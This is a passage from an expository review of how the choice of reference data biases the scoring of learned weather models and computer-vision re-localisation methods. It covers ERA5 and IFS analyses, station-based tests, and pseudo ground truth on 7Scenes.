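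$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{CRPS}(\hat F_i, y_i).$$

If a model forecasts 10, 12 and 14 degrees on three days and the reference values are 13, 15 and 17, the RMSE is 3 degrees. The potential CRPS is 0, because the forecasts are in the right order and recalibration can map each one to the correct value. If the reference values are instead 15, 13 and 17, the first two days are in the wrong order. Recalibration then pools those days and gives each equal chances of 13 and 15, which scores 0.5 on each. The third day still scores 0, so the average is 0.33.

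The potential CRPS therefore measures how well the forecasts separate warmer days from colder ones, regardless of whether the forecast temperatures are right. In the simulation, all four forecasts scored 3.52. The potential CRPS also addresses a related complaint, that benchmarks tend to compare learned models with raw physics-based output, which weather services normally correct statistically before publishing. Rasp and colleagues cite improvements of up to 20 percent in CRPS from such corrections, and note that learned models already make some of them implicitly.

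Recalibration removes part of the advantage a model gets from a related reference. It fits each model to the reference in use, so a constant offset between the IFS and ERA5 at a given place no longer counts against the IFS. If ERA5 is always 3 degrees too cold in some valley, the recalibrated IFS learns to subtract 3 degrees. A similar correction let the IFS ensemble overtake two learned models on ERA5 in the study of record heat.

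Gneiting and colleagues fit one curve per grid point to the midnight and noon forecasts together, so a shared error that is too warm at night and too cold by day would largely remain. So would a shared error that depends on the weather, such as clouds that both the reference and a model put in the wrong place. The method makes scoring fairer by reducing the effects of the training loss and fixed biases, but ERA5 is still not an independent reference.

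The recalibration also fits its curve to the same cases it is scored on, whereas a forecaster would have to fit it to past data. This makes the result somewhat optimistic. Gneiting and colleagues argue that this roughly offsets the advantage that real ensembles get from using more information than a single forecast. For the IFS, the potential CRPS of the single high-resolution forecast came close to the actual CRPS of the operational ensemble. It was slightly too optimistic at a lead time of one day and too pessimistic at seven and ten days.

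### What happens when the references are swapped

Gneiting and colleagues applied their method to the WeatherBench 2 forecasts for 2020, for sea-level pressure, 10-metre wind speed and 2-metre temperature at lead times from one to ten days. They first made what they call the cleanest comparison, in which every model starts from the IFS analysis and is scored against it. GraphCast had the best potential CRPS for every variable and lead time. Pangu-Weather generally beat the IFS on pressure and wind, but the IFS beat it on temperature.

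They then compared the IFS with the versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ERA5, scoring all three against both ERA5 and the IFS analysis. For pressure and wind, GraphCast generally ranked first, Pangu-Weather second and the IFS third under both references. For 2-metre temperature, the IFS's rank depended on the reference.

A significance test at each of the 29,040 grid points checked whether the differences could be due to chance. The test takes the difference between two models' scores through the year and cuts it into blocks of several days, because errors on neighbouring days are related. It then flips the sign of each block at random and counts how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. The tests supported the ranking of the models for pressure and wind. For temperature they supported GraphCast over Pangu-Weather, but the comparisons with the IFS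 changed with the reference and the lead time, and at very many grid points the difference was not significant.

Gneiting and colleagues say the starting data mask real differences in temperature skill. That is probably part of the explanation, but their design cannot separate this effect from that of a model's relationship to the reference data, because the model that starts from ERA5 was also trained on ERA5. Recalibration had already removed constant offsets at each grid point, so whatever reversed the temperature ranking must vary over time.

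In another of their comparisons, starting from the reference analysis did not always give a model the better score. Scored against ERA5, the ERA5-started versions of the two learned models beat the IFS-started versions, most clearly for GraphCast's one-day temperature forecasts. Scored against the IFS analysis, neither version had a consistent advantage. The IFS-started version began from the reference itself, but the ERA5-started version began from a state that included later observations, and the two advantages seem to have roughly cancelled.

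They also scored each version of a learned model against the analysis it started from, as happens under WeatherBench 2's rule. Their skill measure runs from 0 for a forecast with no information to 1 for a perfect one. Pangu-Weather's one-day temperature forecasts scored 0.843 with the IFS analysis and 0.865 with ERA5, and in the other 29 comparisons the difference was at most 0.018. Gneiting and colleagues take these small differences as a sign that both analyses are good. A more cautious reading is that the learned models match each analysis about equally well when they start from it, which would also happen if both analyses had errors of similar size.

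### Extremes

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* extends the potential CRPS to rare weather. The CRPS can be calculated by adding up, over every possible threshold, the squared difference between the forecast probability of staying below the threshold and the outcome (1 if the weather stayed below it, 0 if not). The extended version counts only thresholds above a chosen extreme value, such as the local record for the month, or below it for cold records. It includes days with and without extremes, so it penalises false alarms as well as misses.

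The ranking of the models changed little as the threshold rose. Against ERA5, GraphCast beat the IFS on monthly records for every variable and lead time. The IFS-started version of GraphCast also generally beat the IFS against the IFS analysis, though its advantage was smaller for temperature at short lead times. For values above the historical 99th percentile, no model was significantly better than all the others in 93.5 percent of the combinations of place, variable and lead time.

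This conflicts with a study of record-breaking weather by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found the IFS ahead of the learned models. They scored the IFS against its own analysis and the learned models against ERA5, but the IFS was still ahead when they used its analysis as the reference for all the models. The cause appears to be that they scored only the cases in which a record had occurred, which favours a model that forecasts records often, even if many of them are false alarms.

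In a parallel test of record heat, cold and wind in 2022, the group behind the extended score started GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and the IFS from the same analysis and used that analysis as the reference. The IFS won when only actual records were scored. With the threshold-weighted potential CRPS, it was best at short lead times but not consistently ahead at longer ones. With a squared-error score that emphasises extremes, it came last at longer lead times. The learned models forecast records less often, so most of their errors were misses, while most of the IFS's errors were false alarms. Even with the same starting analysis and reference, the ranking depended on how each score defined a good forecast of a record.

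To see what a forecaster could achieve in practice, Biegert and colleagues fitted the recalibration for Pangu-Weather and the IFS to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. The two models' ranking mostly stayed the same for the highest and lowest 1 percent of values. But for one-day forecasts of extreme pressure, the scores were about six times worse than the potential scores, so people using a forecast can get much worse results for extremes than its potential score suggests.

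### The same start and the same reference

Several of these authors favour giving every model the same starting data and the same reference. In practice this usually means using the IFS analysis for both, since ERA5 is not available in time for real forecasts. Doing so removes any advantage from the look-ahead in ERA5, as well as the IFS's error at hour zero. Rasp and colleagues encourage developers to do this, and they included IFS-started versions of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast in WeatherBench 2, which scored very close to the ERA5-started ones.

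Scoring forecasts against the IFS analysis does not make the reference independent of the contestants, because that analysis comes from the physics-based contestant's own model family. A learned model trained only on ERA5, such as Pangu-Weather, is both started from and scored against an analysis it was not trained on.

Developers can fine-tune a learned model by training it further on IFS analyses, as they did for GraphCast's IFS-started version. In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Microsoft's Aurora on hour-zero IFS states, which they describe as an accurate ground truth. They report that Aurora beat leading physics-based models on 92 percent of targets in ten-day global forecasts at a resolution of 0.1 degrees. After fine-tuning, the learned model and the IFS are both related to the IFS analysis, but in different ways. The IFS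 shares errors with the analysis because its physics helped to produce it, while the learned model has picked up whatever recurring errors help it to predict the analysis. No one has shown that these two relationships give equal advantages. In Gneiting and colleagues' comparison, the fine-tuned GraphCast beat the IFS on 2-metre temperature, but Pangu-Weather, which had no fine-tuning, did not. Fine-tuning may explain this, although the two models also differ in design.

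Fine-tuning also leaked test data into training. Biegert and colleagues point out that the IFS-started GraphCast in WeatherBench 2 was trained on IFS data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year, 2020. Gneiting and colleagues used the same year of the same archive, so the caveat also applies to their comparison, in which GraphCast came first throughout. The size of the effect is unknown, but the ERA5 version of GraphCast, which was not trained on 2020 data, also did well.

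The alternative is to start both the physics-based and the learned models from ERA5 and score them against it. ECMWF has made ten-day forecasts this way, running the version of the IFS that produced ERA5 from ERA5's own states and at its resolution. Rasp and colleagues call these forecasts a like-for-like baseline for a learned model trained on ERA5. The physics-based model is as closely related to the reference as possible, so a learned model that beats it has not won only because of its own connection to ERA5. But the baseline is an older and coarser version of the IFS, and Rasp and colleagues expect it to be less skilful than the operational model of 2020. Beating it is therefore weak evidence of how a learned model compares with the current IFS.

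### Which analysis is closer to the truth?

If one analysis were clearly closer to the real atmosphere, it would be the natural reference for everyone. The arguments for the IFS analysis are its finer grid and newer model, and Gupta and colleagues say it also agrees better with observations, particularly near the surface.

The main argument for ERA5 is its longer observation window. Rasp and colleagues say this helps determine the state of the atmosphere, and Gneiting and colleagues suggest it may help most with 2-metre temperature. Using later observations in a forecast's starting state gives it an unfair advantage, but using them in a reference is a benefit, because the reference can be produced after all the observations are available.

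Both arguments can be right, because a newer model and a longer window can each improve an analysis. Which matters more probably depends on the variable. According to Rasp and colleagues, reanalyses represent upper-air heights, temperatures and winds well. The choice of reference hardly affects scores for the 500 hPa height at five days. Near the ground, stations are sparse in many regions and models handle small-scale processes less well, so the two analyses differ more. For short-range forecasts of 2-metre temperature, a ranking based on only one analysis should carry little weight.

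Gneiting and colleagues report scores against both analyses, which shows when a ranking depends on the choice. A ranking that holds under both is more credible, but the test is limited because ERA5 comes from an earlier version of the IFS and the two analyses use many of the same observations. Gupta and colleagues warn that the difference between them therefore probably understates ERA5's true error, especially where both have the same average bias. If both analyses were half a degree too warm over the same region, for example, switching between them would not change the ranking or reveal the error.

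## Do learned weather models keep their lead against direct measurements?

Thermometers, wind sensors and rain gauges measure the weather independently of ERA5 and the IFS, so their errors have little in common with those of any forecast model. If the learned models lead mostly because they are scored against a related analysis, their lead should shrink or disappear when they are scored against these instruments instead. So far, the result depends on the variable, the place, and whether the model was also trained on station readings.

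In *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2023), ECMWF scientists Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues compared Pangu-Weather with the IFS, starting both from the operational IFS analysis. They describe this as the first comparison of a learned and a physics-based model from the same starting state in near-operational conditions. They scored forecasts of 850 hPa temperature and 500 hPa height over the Northern Hemisphere for the winter of 2022/23 against the IFS analysis. Beyond three days, Pangu-Weather's RMSE was as good as that of the IFS. They then scored 2-metre temperature against readings from European weather stations, for that winter and the summer before it. Pangu-Weather again did well on RMSE, although in summer it had a bias that grew with lead time. Six days ahead, it was also better than the IFS at telling unusually hot days from other days, after an adjustment for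 each model's typical temperatures.

This shows that a learned model could be competitive at European stations, but not how much a related reference had inflated its scores. The two references covered different variables, so the same forecast could not be scored against both. The analysis also came from the IFS, which gave Pangu-Weather no family advantage, and the comparison did not include ERA5, the reference that would have favoured Pangu-Weather.

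On 22 February 2023 the station at Sodankylä in Finland recorded −29 °C, and both models had forecast a much milder night. The IFS has trouble forecasting clear winter nights over snow, when the air closest to the ground gets extremely cold. Pangu-Weather was trained on ERA5, which an older version of the IFS produced, so it may have picked up the same weakness.

### Why errors are larger at a station

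India has supplied a much-cited figure for the gap between the two kinds of reference. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, tested seven learned models on readings from 458 stations of the Indian Meteorological Department in 2022. The models were Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, GenCast, Aurora, two versions of NVIDIA's FourCastNet, and AIFS, which is ECMWF's own learned model. The mean absolute errors for 2-metre temperature and 10-metre wind were 15 to 45 percent larger against the stations than against ERA5. (For forecasts 15 days ahead, the same paper gives a factor of about two, which doesn't fit that range.)

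Most of the models were closest to the data they had trained on. All except Aurora had their lowest errors against ERA5, though GraphCast did so only for the first day. After that, GraphCast was closest to ECMWF's operational forecasts, probably because its developers had fine-tuned it on ECMWF's operational data. Aurora, which had trained on sixteen datasets from different weather and climate models, was also closest to the operational forecasts.

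Gupta and colleagues do not report the IFS's error at the same 458 stations, so their results cannot show whether the learned models lost their lead. They use the IFS ensemble average as another reference for the learned models and as the baseline for colouring a chart of those models' errors. The 15 to 45 percent figure compares each learned model's error against one reference with its error against another. The IFS would very likely have scored worse at the stations too, because a station reading and a grid-cell value represent different things.

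A model with a 0.25-degree grid gives one temperature for an area roughly 28 km across. In hilly country that area may include a valley floor and the ridges above it. If the area's average temperature is 20 degrees and a thermometer in the valley reads 24, a perfect forecast of the average is wrong by 4 degrees at the station. This difference between a measurement at one point and a model value for a whole grid cell is the *representativeness error*. It affects a score in the same way as an error in the reference. If it is unrelated to the forecast's error, it adds the same amount to the mean square error of every model on that grid.

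Suppose a forecast of the cell average has an RMSE of 1.5 degrees, and the mismatch between the cell average and the station value is typically 1.2 degrees. The forecast's RMSE at the stations is then √(2.25 + 1.44) = 1.92 degrees, or 28 percent more. This increase is well within the range from India, although the example assumes no relation between the model and the reference. A gap between station scores and analysis scores is therefore not evidence of circularity by itself. Better evidence would be a larger gap for the related model than for an unrelated one at the same stations.

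The mismatch also depends on grid spacing. Conditions vary less within a 9 km cell than within a 28 km cell, so a finer model has an advantage at stations regardless of who made the reference.

Part of the temperature mismatch comes from a fixed difference in height between the model's cell and the station, which evaluators can correct for. Air cools by about 6.5 degrees per kilometre of altitude on average, so if the cell has an average height of 900 metres and the station stands at 300, the correction adds 0.6 × 6.5 = 3.9 degrees to the forecast. That would remove nearly all of the 4-degree error in the valley example. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues corrected their forecasts for height. Gupta and colleagues describe no such step, so some of their temperature gap may come from the terrain alone. The correction can fail on still winter nights, when cold air collects on valley floors and the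 slopes above are warmer, because it then shifts the forecast in the wrong direction. There is no equally simple correction for wind or rain.

The Indian rainfall results suggest more directly that the models inherited something from ERA5. GraphCast and AIFS agreed more closely with ERA5's rainfall, which uses no rainfall measurements from India, than with a gridded dataset built from up to 6,995 Indian rain gauges. Day-ahead forecasts had too much light rain and too little moderate and heavy rain compared with the gauges. The models were also slightly too wet over the season, but Gupta and colleagues suspect that much of this excess comes from the gauge data. Gauges miss some rain because of wind and splashing, and a sparse network can miss local storms.

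### Swapping the reference in northern Norway

*A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, September 2026) scored the IFS and learned models at the same places against both kinds of reference. It covered forecasts of 10-metre wind speed made 6 to 72 hours ahead, from 2016 to 2022, at 12 stations among fjords, coastal ridges and one inland valley. Each model had about 367,000 pairs of forecast and reading. GraphCast and FourCastNet 3 had both trained on ERA5 and started their forecasts from it. The IFS forecasts came from the WeatherBench 2 archive.

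| Wind speed data | RMSE against ERA5 (m/s) | RMSE against stations (m/s) | Average error against stations (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 1.14 | 2.94 | −1.26 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 1.24 | 2.96 | −0.85 |
| IFS | 1.31 | 2.89 | −1.21 |
| ERA5 itself | – | 2.71 | −0.89 |

The IFS ranked last when scored against ERA5 but first when scored against the stations. ERA5's error at the stations was 2.71 m/s, many times larger than any difference between the models.

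The errors of all three forecasts more than doubled when measured against stations instead of ERA5, so most of the increase is unrelated to model family. Mean square error rose by about 7.3 for GraphCast, 7.2 for FourCastNet 3 and 6.6 for the IFS. The extra 0.6 to 0.7 for the learned models is roughly the advantage they had gained by resembling ERA5 more than the IFS does. The IFS leads by only 0.3 to 0.4 at the stations, so that advantage was large enough to reverse the ranking. (These figures are approximate because the published RMSEs are averages over stations.) The advantage may come from the ERA5 training, the ERA5 starting data or both, and the study cannot separate them.

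FourCastNet 3 is the clearest example of a model inheriting a bias from ERA5. At the stations, its winds were on average 0.85 m/s too weak, and ERA5's were 0.89 m/s too weak. Measured against ERA5, its average error was only 0.04 m/s, so its average wind would score as nearly perfect on a benchmark based on ERA5, despite the shortfall at the stations.

The IFS's lead at the stations is small, and its statistical significance depends on the test. When Chen and colleagues resampled the 12 stations to estimate how much the result might change at other sites, the IFS was significantly better than FourCastNet 3 but not than GraphCast. When they resampled blocks of days and kept the stations fixed, it was significantly better than both. With so few stations, it is safer to conclude that the learned models lost their lead in this region than that they fell clearly behind.

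The set-up also put each side at some disadvantage. Chen and colleagues used IFS forecasts on a 0.25-degree grid, which loses detail from the original 9 km forecasts. They used only one randomly drawn member of FourCastNet 3's ensemble, and a single member usually has a higher RMSE than the ensemble average. The learned models, however, started at midnight from ERA5, which for that hour uses observations made up to nine hours later.

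The test period included the last training years of both learned models, but this leakage cannot explain why they lost their lead, because it would have helped them. Chen and colleagues compared each model's station errors in its training years, going back to 2010, with its errors in later years and found no significant difference. But the IFS's lead over the two models was not significant in 2016 and 2017 and was significant in most years from 2018 on, so including training years may have slightly improved the learned models' results.

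In strong winds, above 10.8 m/s, FourCastNet 3 had the lowest RMSE, at 5.77 m/s against 6.01 for GraphCast and 6.05 for the IFS. All three underestimated these winds by about 5 m/s or more on average. Ranking models only on strong winds, like ranking them only on record days, favours a model that forecasts stronger winds in general, and FourCastNet 3 underestimated wind speed the least overall.

A model can also match station readings for the wrong reason. Errors were lowest at Bardufoss, a sheltered valley site where the wind is usually weak. Chen and colleagues suggest that the coarse grids may treat the valley as rough mountain terrain, which slows the wind in the model. The forecasts would then be close to the readings even though the models don't represent the valley.

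### WeatherNext 3 at stations it had not seen

Developers can also train a model directly on the station readings. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a global model from Google, trained on ERA5, recent IFS data and satellite images, that has a separate output for temperature and humidity at weather stations. This output can make a forecast for any point on Earth, given the point's elevation and whether it is on land or at sea.

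The station data came from about 5,000 airport stations (the METAR network), about 15,000 stations in denser regional networks (Mesonet), mostly in Europe and North America, and ships and buoys. Rasp and colleagues excluded a fixed, random 5 percent of the METAR and Mesonet stations from training. They trained the model on data through 2023 and tested it on 2024, so the test covered both new places and a new year.

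At the excluded METAR stations, the CRPS for 2-metre temperature was up to 40 percent lower than the IFS ensemble's at short lead times. It was up to 30 percent lower than that of WeatherNext 2, the previous version, which had no station output. The gain over the IFS ensemble was similar for relative humidity.

These percentages combine a better forecast of the weather with a better translation from the weather to station readings. The IFS ensemble received a height correction but no statistical adjustment to station readings, although weather services have used such adjustments for decades. WeatherNext 3 learned one during training. Rasp and colleagues present this as an advantage because the model needs no separate correction step, but a statistically adjusted IFS ensemble would have been a stronger baseline.

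The wind results measure forecasting skill more cleanly because WeatherNext 3 had no station winds in its training data. For 10-metre wind at short lead times, its ordinary gridded output, trained on analyses, had a CRPS about 5 percent lower than those of the comparison models. It had a similar advantage over WeatherNext 2, the IFS ensemble and the ensemble version of AIFS from 1 July to 11 August 2026. A learned model can therefore outperform the IFS ensemble at stations without training on station readings, but by much less than 40 percent. Possible reasons for the difference from the Norwegian results include a newer model, a finer grid and stations all over the world instead of in difficult terrain.

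The excluded stations are a good test, but a random station in a dense network often has neighbours that were in the training data. In places with few stations, such as the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans, early versions of the station output had strong biases. The developers greatly reduced these biases, without worsening the scores at the excluded stations, by adding 2,000 "pseudo-stations" at random locations for every hour and filling them with values from ERA5 or IFS data. But where stations are sparse, the station output still learns largely from ERA5 and the IFS, and there are few real stations to reveal any errors it picks up from them.

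The developers also used ERA5 to filter the training observations, discarding any that differed from it by more than 5 °C, or 5 m/s for wind. A limit this tight could remove genuine readings, for instance from a cold valley that ERA5 does not resolve. The developers filtered the test data using only the quality flags supplied with the observations. If the ERA5 filter affected the scores, it probably hurt WeatherNext 3, because the test included kinds of cases that the filter had removed from training.

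Rasp and colleagues also checked whether the model had memorised its training stations. Its temperature errors were almost equal at training stations and excluded ones, but its humidity errors were slightly lower at the training stations, which points to mild overfitting. The gridded temperature output did poorly at the stations in the first hours of the forecast, probably because all ensemble members began from nearly the same analysis, which disagreed with the stations. It improved sharply as the members spread out.

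### Two rainfall outputs from one model

WeatherNext 3 is close to a controlled experiment on related references, because it has two rainfall outputs that share most of one network. One learned to predict IMERG, a NASA product that estimates rain worldwide from satellite measurements and adjusts the estimates using rain gauges. The other learned to predict PARDIG, Google's own rainfall estimate, which comes from a separate neural network that learned to match rain measured by a satellite radar.

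Rasp and colleagues scored both outputs for 2024 against IMERG, a network of ground radars in the United States, and rain gauges. The IMERG output had the lower CRPS against IMERG, and the PARDIG output had the lower CRPS against the radars. Both had the same starting data and weather, so the reversal must come mostly from the data each was trained to reproduce. PARDIG may simply be the better product, since it matched ground radar and gauges more closely than IMERG did in Google's internal checks. That would explain the PARDIG output's lead against the radars, but the IMERG output's lead against IMERG shows that an output can score better by repeating the errors of a less accurate reference.

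The difference between the two outputs was less clear at the gauges. The PARDIG output had better Brier scores there in 2024. (The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.) During the six weeks in summer 2026, the two outputs had about the same CRPS at the gauges, although PARDIG was still clearly ahead against the radars.

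The PARDIG output's advantage over earlier models also depended on the reference. At early lead times, its CRPS was up to 60 percent lower than those of WeatherNext 2 and the IFS ensemble against IMERG, up to 30 percent lower against the radars and up to 10 percent lower against the gauges. Neither earlier model had trained on IMERG. Rasp and colleagues state that IMERG is not an independent reference for WeatherNext 3 and could influence even the PARDIG output, because the developers trained it together with the IMERG output. The satellite radar behind PARDIG belongs to the same space programme as the instruments behind IMERG, so the two products may share some errors.

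The fall from 60 to 10 percent may not measure the size of the circular advantage, because noise in the reference could produce the same numbers. Suppose an old model has a mean square error of 1.0 against the true rain and a new one has 0.4, a gain of 60 percent. A reference whose error is unrelated to the models' errors adds the same amount to both scores. If it adds 1.0, the scores are 2.0 and 1.4, and the gain is 30 percent. If it adds 5.0, they are 6.0 and 5.4, and the gain is 10 percent, though the new model is equally good in all three cases. Rain gauges are a plausible source of such noise, because each one samples a tiny area and a shower can miss it by a few hundred metres. Noise does not add to the CRPS as simply as it does to squared error, but it will generally reduce a percentage gain there too.

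The three tests also differed in accumulation time and coverage. The gauge scores used 24-hour rainfall totals, while the IMERG and radar scores used six-hour totals, in which the timing of a shower matters more. IMERG covers the whole globe, including the tropics and oceans, but the radars cover only the contiguous United States and the gauges are unevenly spread. If the older models forecast rain worst in the tropics, for example, a global test would show a larger improvement than an American one.

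The change in order between the two outputs is therefore stronger evidence of circularity than the shrinking percentages. Unrelated noise narrows the difference between two forecasts but wouldn't normally reverse their order. When noise does favour one forecast in a CRPS comparison, it favours the one with more spread. The PARDIG output is the sharper of the two, so noise in the radar data should have put it at a disadvantage, but it still scored better.

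The real improvement in rainfall forecasts is probably between 10 and 60 percent. Noise likely makes the gauge figure too low, and IMERG's connection to the model family likely makes the IMERG figure too high.

### ObsCast, trained without a physics-based model

A learned model that has never used output from a physics-based model cannot inherit that model's errors. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, ObsCast, built at Microsoft. It forecasts near-surface weather over land up to 18 hours ahead on a grid of 0.05 degrees (about 5 km), with versions for the contiguous United States and Europe.

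Its first network produces an analysis from station readings, satellite images and radar. During training, the developers hid a station's reading and made the network reconstruct it from the surrounding data, so that it could later estimate conditions in places without a station. They then ran this network on data from several past years to create a history of analyses, and trained a second network to forecast the next analyses from recent observations.

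Zhao and colleagues set aside about 800 American and 280 European stations, which neither network used for input or training. The readings came from WeatherReal, a quality-controlled collection of station data. The researchers tested the American version on the first three days of each month of 2023 and the European version on the same days of 2024.

At these stations, ObsCast had a lower RMSE than the physics-based models for most variables and lead times. In Europe, those models were the IFS and the American global model, GFS. In the United States, they also included HRRR, the American weather service's 3 km regional model. HRRR was slightly better than ObsCast for temperature beyond 14 hours, and in Europe the IFS was slightly better for temperature and dew point in the last few hours of the forecast.

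Excluding stations mattered more here than it did for WeatherNext 3. Zhao and colleagues compared ObsCast's American analysis with RTMA, an official analysis designed to stay close to observations, and give the reduction in RMSE at both groups of stations:

| Variable | Reduction at training stations | Reduction at excluded stations |
|---|---|---|
| 2-metre temperature | 11.2% | 5.9% |
| 2-metre dew point | 12.9% | 2.9% |
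| 10-metre wind speed | 31.8% | 17.5% |
| 2-metre specific humidity | 34.5% | 31.5% |

ObsCast's analysis beat RTMA at both the training stations and the excluded stations, but at the excluded stations its advantage was about half as large for temperature and wind, and less than a quarter as large for dew point. Testing only at the training stations would have exaggerated the improvement.

Zhao and colleagues also scored the forecasts against ObsCast's own analysis, a related reference. In the United States, ObsCast then had the lowest RMSE for every variable at every lead time, and HRRR's advantage for temperature at longer lead times appeared only against station measurements. In Europe, ObsCast forecast light rain (0.1 mm per hour or more) better than the IFS for the first nine hours when scored against its own analysis, but for only about five hours when scored against rain gauges. Forecasts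 usually score better against their own analysis, and ObsCast's did too, even though its analysis was made without a physics-based model.

To test whether ObsCast's analyses were also useful for training, Zhao and colleagues trained the same forecasting network on RTMA instead and compared the two versions against readings from the American stations. The version trained on ObsCast's analyses was much better for wind and humidity, about equal for dew point and slightly worse for temperature. Because both versions were scored against station readings, the gains for wind and humidity cannot come from scoring ObsCast against its own analysis.

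ObsCast shows that a learned model can beat strong physics-based models at independent stations for at least part of a day. But both of its regions have dense station networks, and it makes no explicit forecasts above the surface. Its errors grew along the northern border of the United States, where weather arrives from Canada and the system has less information. The forecasts it was compared with were also uncorrected. HRRR is known to forecast stronger winds than stations measure, so giving it the usual statistical correction might remove part of ObsCast's advantage for wind.

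## What happens in computer vision when a program's output is the reference?

Weather researchers can check a forecast against a thermometer, but many computer vision tasks have no comparable instrument, or none that works for thousands of images. Researchers then run an algorithm on the test images and treat its output, which they call *pseudo ground truth*, as a measurement. They can run a cleaner experiment than weather researchers can, because they can keep the images fixed and change the algorithm that produces the reference.

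### Finding where a photograph was taken

Camera re-localisation means working out a camera's *pose*, its position and the direction it was pointing, from one photograph of a known place. Robots use it to find their position on a map, and augmented-reality headsets use it to keep virtual objects in place. In a benchmark, each contestant builds a map from supplied training images with known poses, then estimates the poses of test images.

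*On the Limits of Pseudo Ground Truth in Visual Camera Re-localisation* (Brachmann, Humenberger and colleagues, 2021) explains that people are poor at judging camera poses by eye. Annotators can mark matching points in pairs of images, but a stable pose needs many of them, and the work becomes impractical beyond a few hundred images. External motion-capture systems track the camera very precisely, but someone has to install and calibrate them in every new room. Most benchmarks therefore compute their reference poses, usually with one of two kinds of algorithm.

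Depth-based tracking uses a camera that records the distance to the nearest surface at every pixel. The algorithm turns these distances into 3D points and moves the estimated pose until the points lie on a model of the room built from earlier frames. KinectFusion, a well-known system of this kind, minimises

$$\sum_p \left|\, n_p \cdot (R\,v_p + t - m_p) \,\right|,$$

where $v_p$ is a measured point, $m_p$ the matching point on the model's surface, $n_p$ the direction perpendicular to the surface there, and $R$ and $t$ the camera's rotation and position.

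Structure-from-motion (SfM) needs only ordinary colour images. It finds distinctive features, such as the corner of a poster, that appear in many images. It then adjusts all the poses and the features' 3D positions together until each feature lands where the images show it. Leaving out a term that limits the influence of bad matches, it minimises the *reprojection error*

$$\sum_i \sum_j \left\| x_{ij} - \pi(R_i X_j + t_i) \right\|^2,$$

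where $X_j$ is the 3D position of feature $j$, $x_{ij}$ its pixel position in image $i$, and $\pi$ the calculation that projects a 3D point into an image. The standard program for this is COLMAP.

The two methods tolerate different mistakes. Suppose a camera faces a flat wall 3 metres away with a poster on it. If the estimated pose is 1 cm too far to the left, the depth measurements still fit the wall, but the poster is almost 2 pixels out of place (for a typical focal length of 525 pixels). If the estimate is 1 cm too close to the wall, the depth is wrong by 1 cm, but a feature 200 pixels from the centre of the image moves by only 0.7 pixels. Real rooms have more varied surfaces, which limit both kinds of error but don't remove them. A contestant that minimises the same quantity as the reference algorithm will therefore tend to repeat its mistakes, even if the two share no code or training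 data.

### The same photographs with two references

Brachmann and colleagues tested this on 7Scenes, a popular set of seven small indoor scenes recorded with a Kinect depth camera. The original reference poses came from KinectFusion. The researchers computed a second set with COLMAP, first reconstructing each scene from the training images and then adding the test images while keeping the training poses fixed. For each reference, they retrained the learned methods and rebuilt the maps that the other methods use. They scored each method by the percentage of test images for which it estimated a pose within 5 cm and 5 degrees of the reference.

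Two of the six contestants show the effect best. Active Search, then nearly ten years old, matches hand-designed image features to 3D points and looks for a camera pose with a small reprojection error. COLMAP uses the same type of feature. DSAC* is a neural network that predicts which 3D point in the room each pixel shows. Its depth-based version, DSAC* (+D), aligns those predictions in 3D with the points that the depth camera measured.

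| Method and scene | KinectFusion reference | Intermediate reference | SfM reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Search, all seven scenes | 68.7% | 79.5% | 98.5% |
| Active Search, Pumpkin | 34.1% | 44.9% | 99.6% |
| Active Search, Red Kitchen | 45.1% | 61.1% | 99.8% |
| DSAC* (+D), all seven scenes | 94.7% | 93.2% | 95.3% |
| DSAC* (+D), Pumpkin | 80.9% | 77.6% | 90.9% |
| DSAC* (+D), Red Kitchen | 92.4% | 94.9% | 96.4% |

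When the reference poses came from SfM instead of KinectFusion, Active Search went from last place to first. DSAC* (+D) scored about the same under both references but fell from first place to the bottom ranks because the other methods overtook it. The second method that used depth also fell, and both did worse than their colour-only versions. A researcher using the KinectFusion poses would have concluded that depth data improve re-localisation, and one using the SfM poses would have concluded the opposite.

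Active Search's score may have jumped because it makes the same errors as SfM, or because the KinectFusion training poses had distorted its map. The intermediate reference helps to separate these explanations. Brachmann and colleagues kept the KinectFusion poses for the training images, so the maps stayed the same, and adjusted only the test poses to reduce their reprojection error. Active Search gained 10.8 points from this change, while DSAC* (+D) lost 1.5. Active Search gained the other 19 points only when the training poses changed too, and part of that gain may reflect a better map.

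Neither reference was clearly closer to the truth. The SfM poses had lower reprojection errors (1.24 pixels against 1.76 in the Pumpkin scene, for example), but SfM works by minimising that error. The KinectFusion poses generally aligned the depth maps of different images more closely, which is what KinectFusion is designed to do. When Brachmann and colleagues merged the depth maps into 3D models, the SfM poses gave a more consistent overall layout, with less of the drift that builds up when an algorithm tracks a camera frame by frame, while the KinectFusion poses gave sharper foreground objects. The two references differed by centimetres, and the benchmark separates good methods from bad ones on the same scale.

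The pattern was similar on 12Scenes, another indoor dataset, whose original poses came from a more advanced depth-based system that adjusts all the poses together. Almost every method passed at 5 cm and 5 degrees, so the choice of reference mattered mainly at finer thresholds such as 1 cm and 1 degree. Structure from motion (SfM) failed in two of the twelve scenes because it merged parts of the offices that looked alike but were in different places.

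These results cast doubt on the usual explanation for why learned methods like DSAC* had led on indoor benchmarks and feature-matching methods on outdoor ones. Researchers had attributed the difference to bare indoor walls, which offer few features to match, and to the difficulty of fitting a large outdoor area into one network. But the indoor references mostly came from depth-based tracking and the outdoor ones from SfM, so the references could also explain some of the difference. The experiment covered only indoor scenes, so it cannot show how much of the outdoor lead comes from the references.

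### Training on one reference and scoring on the other

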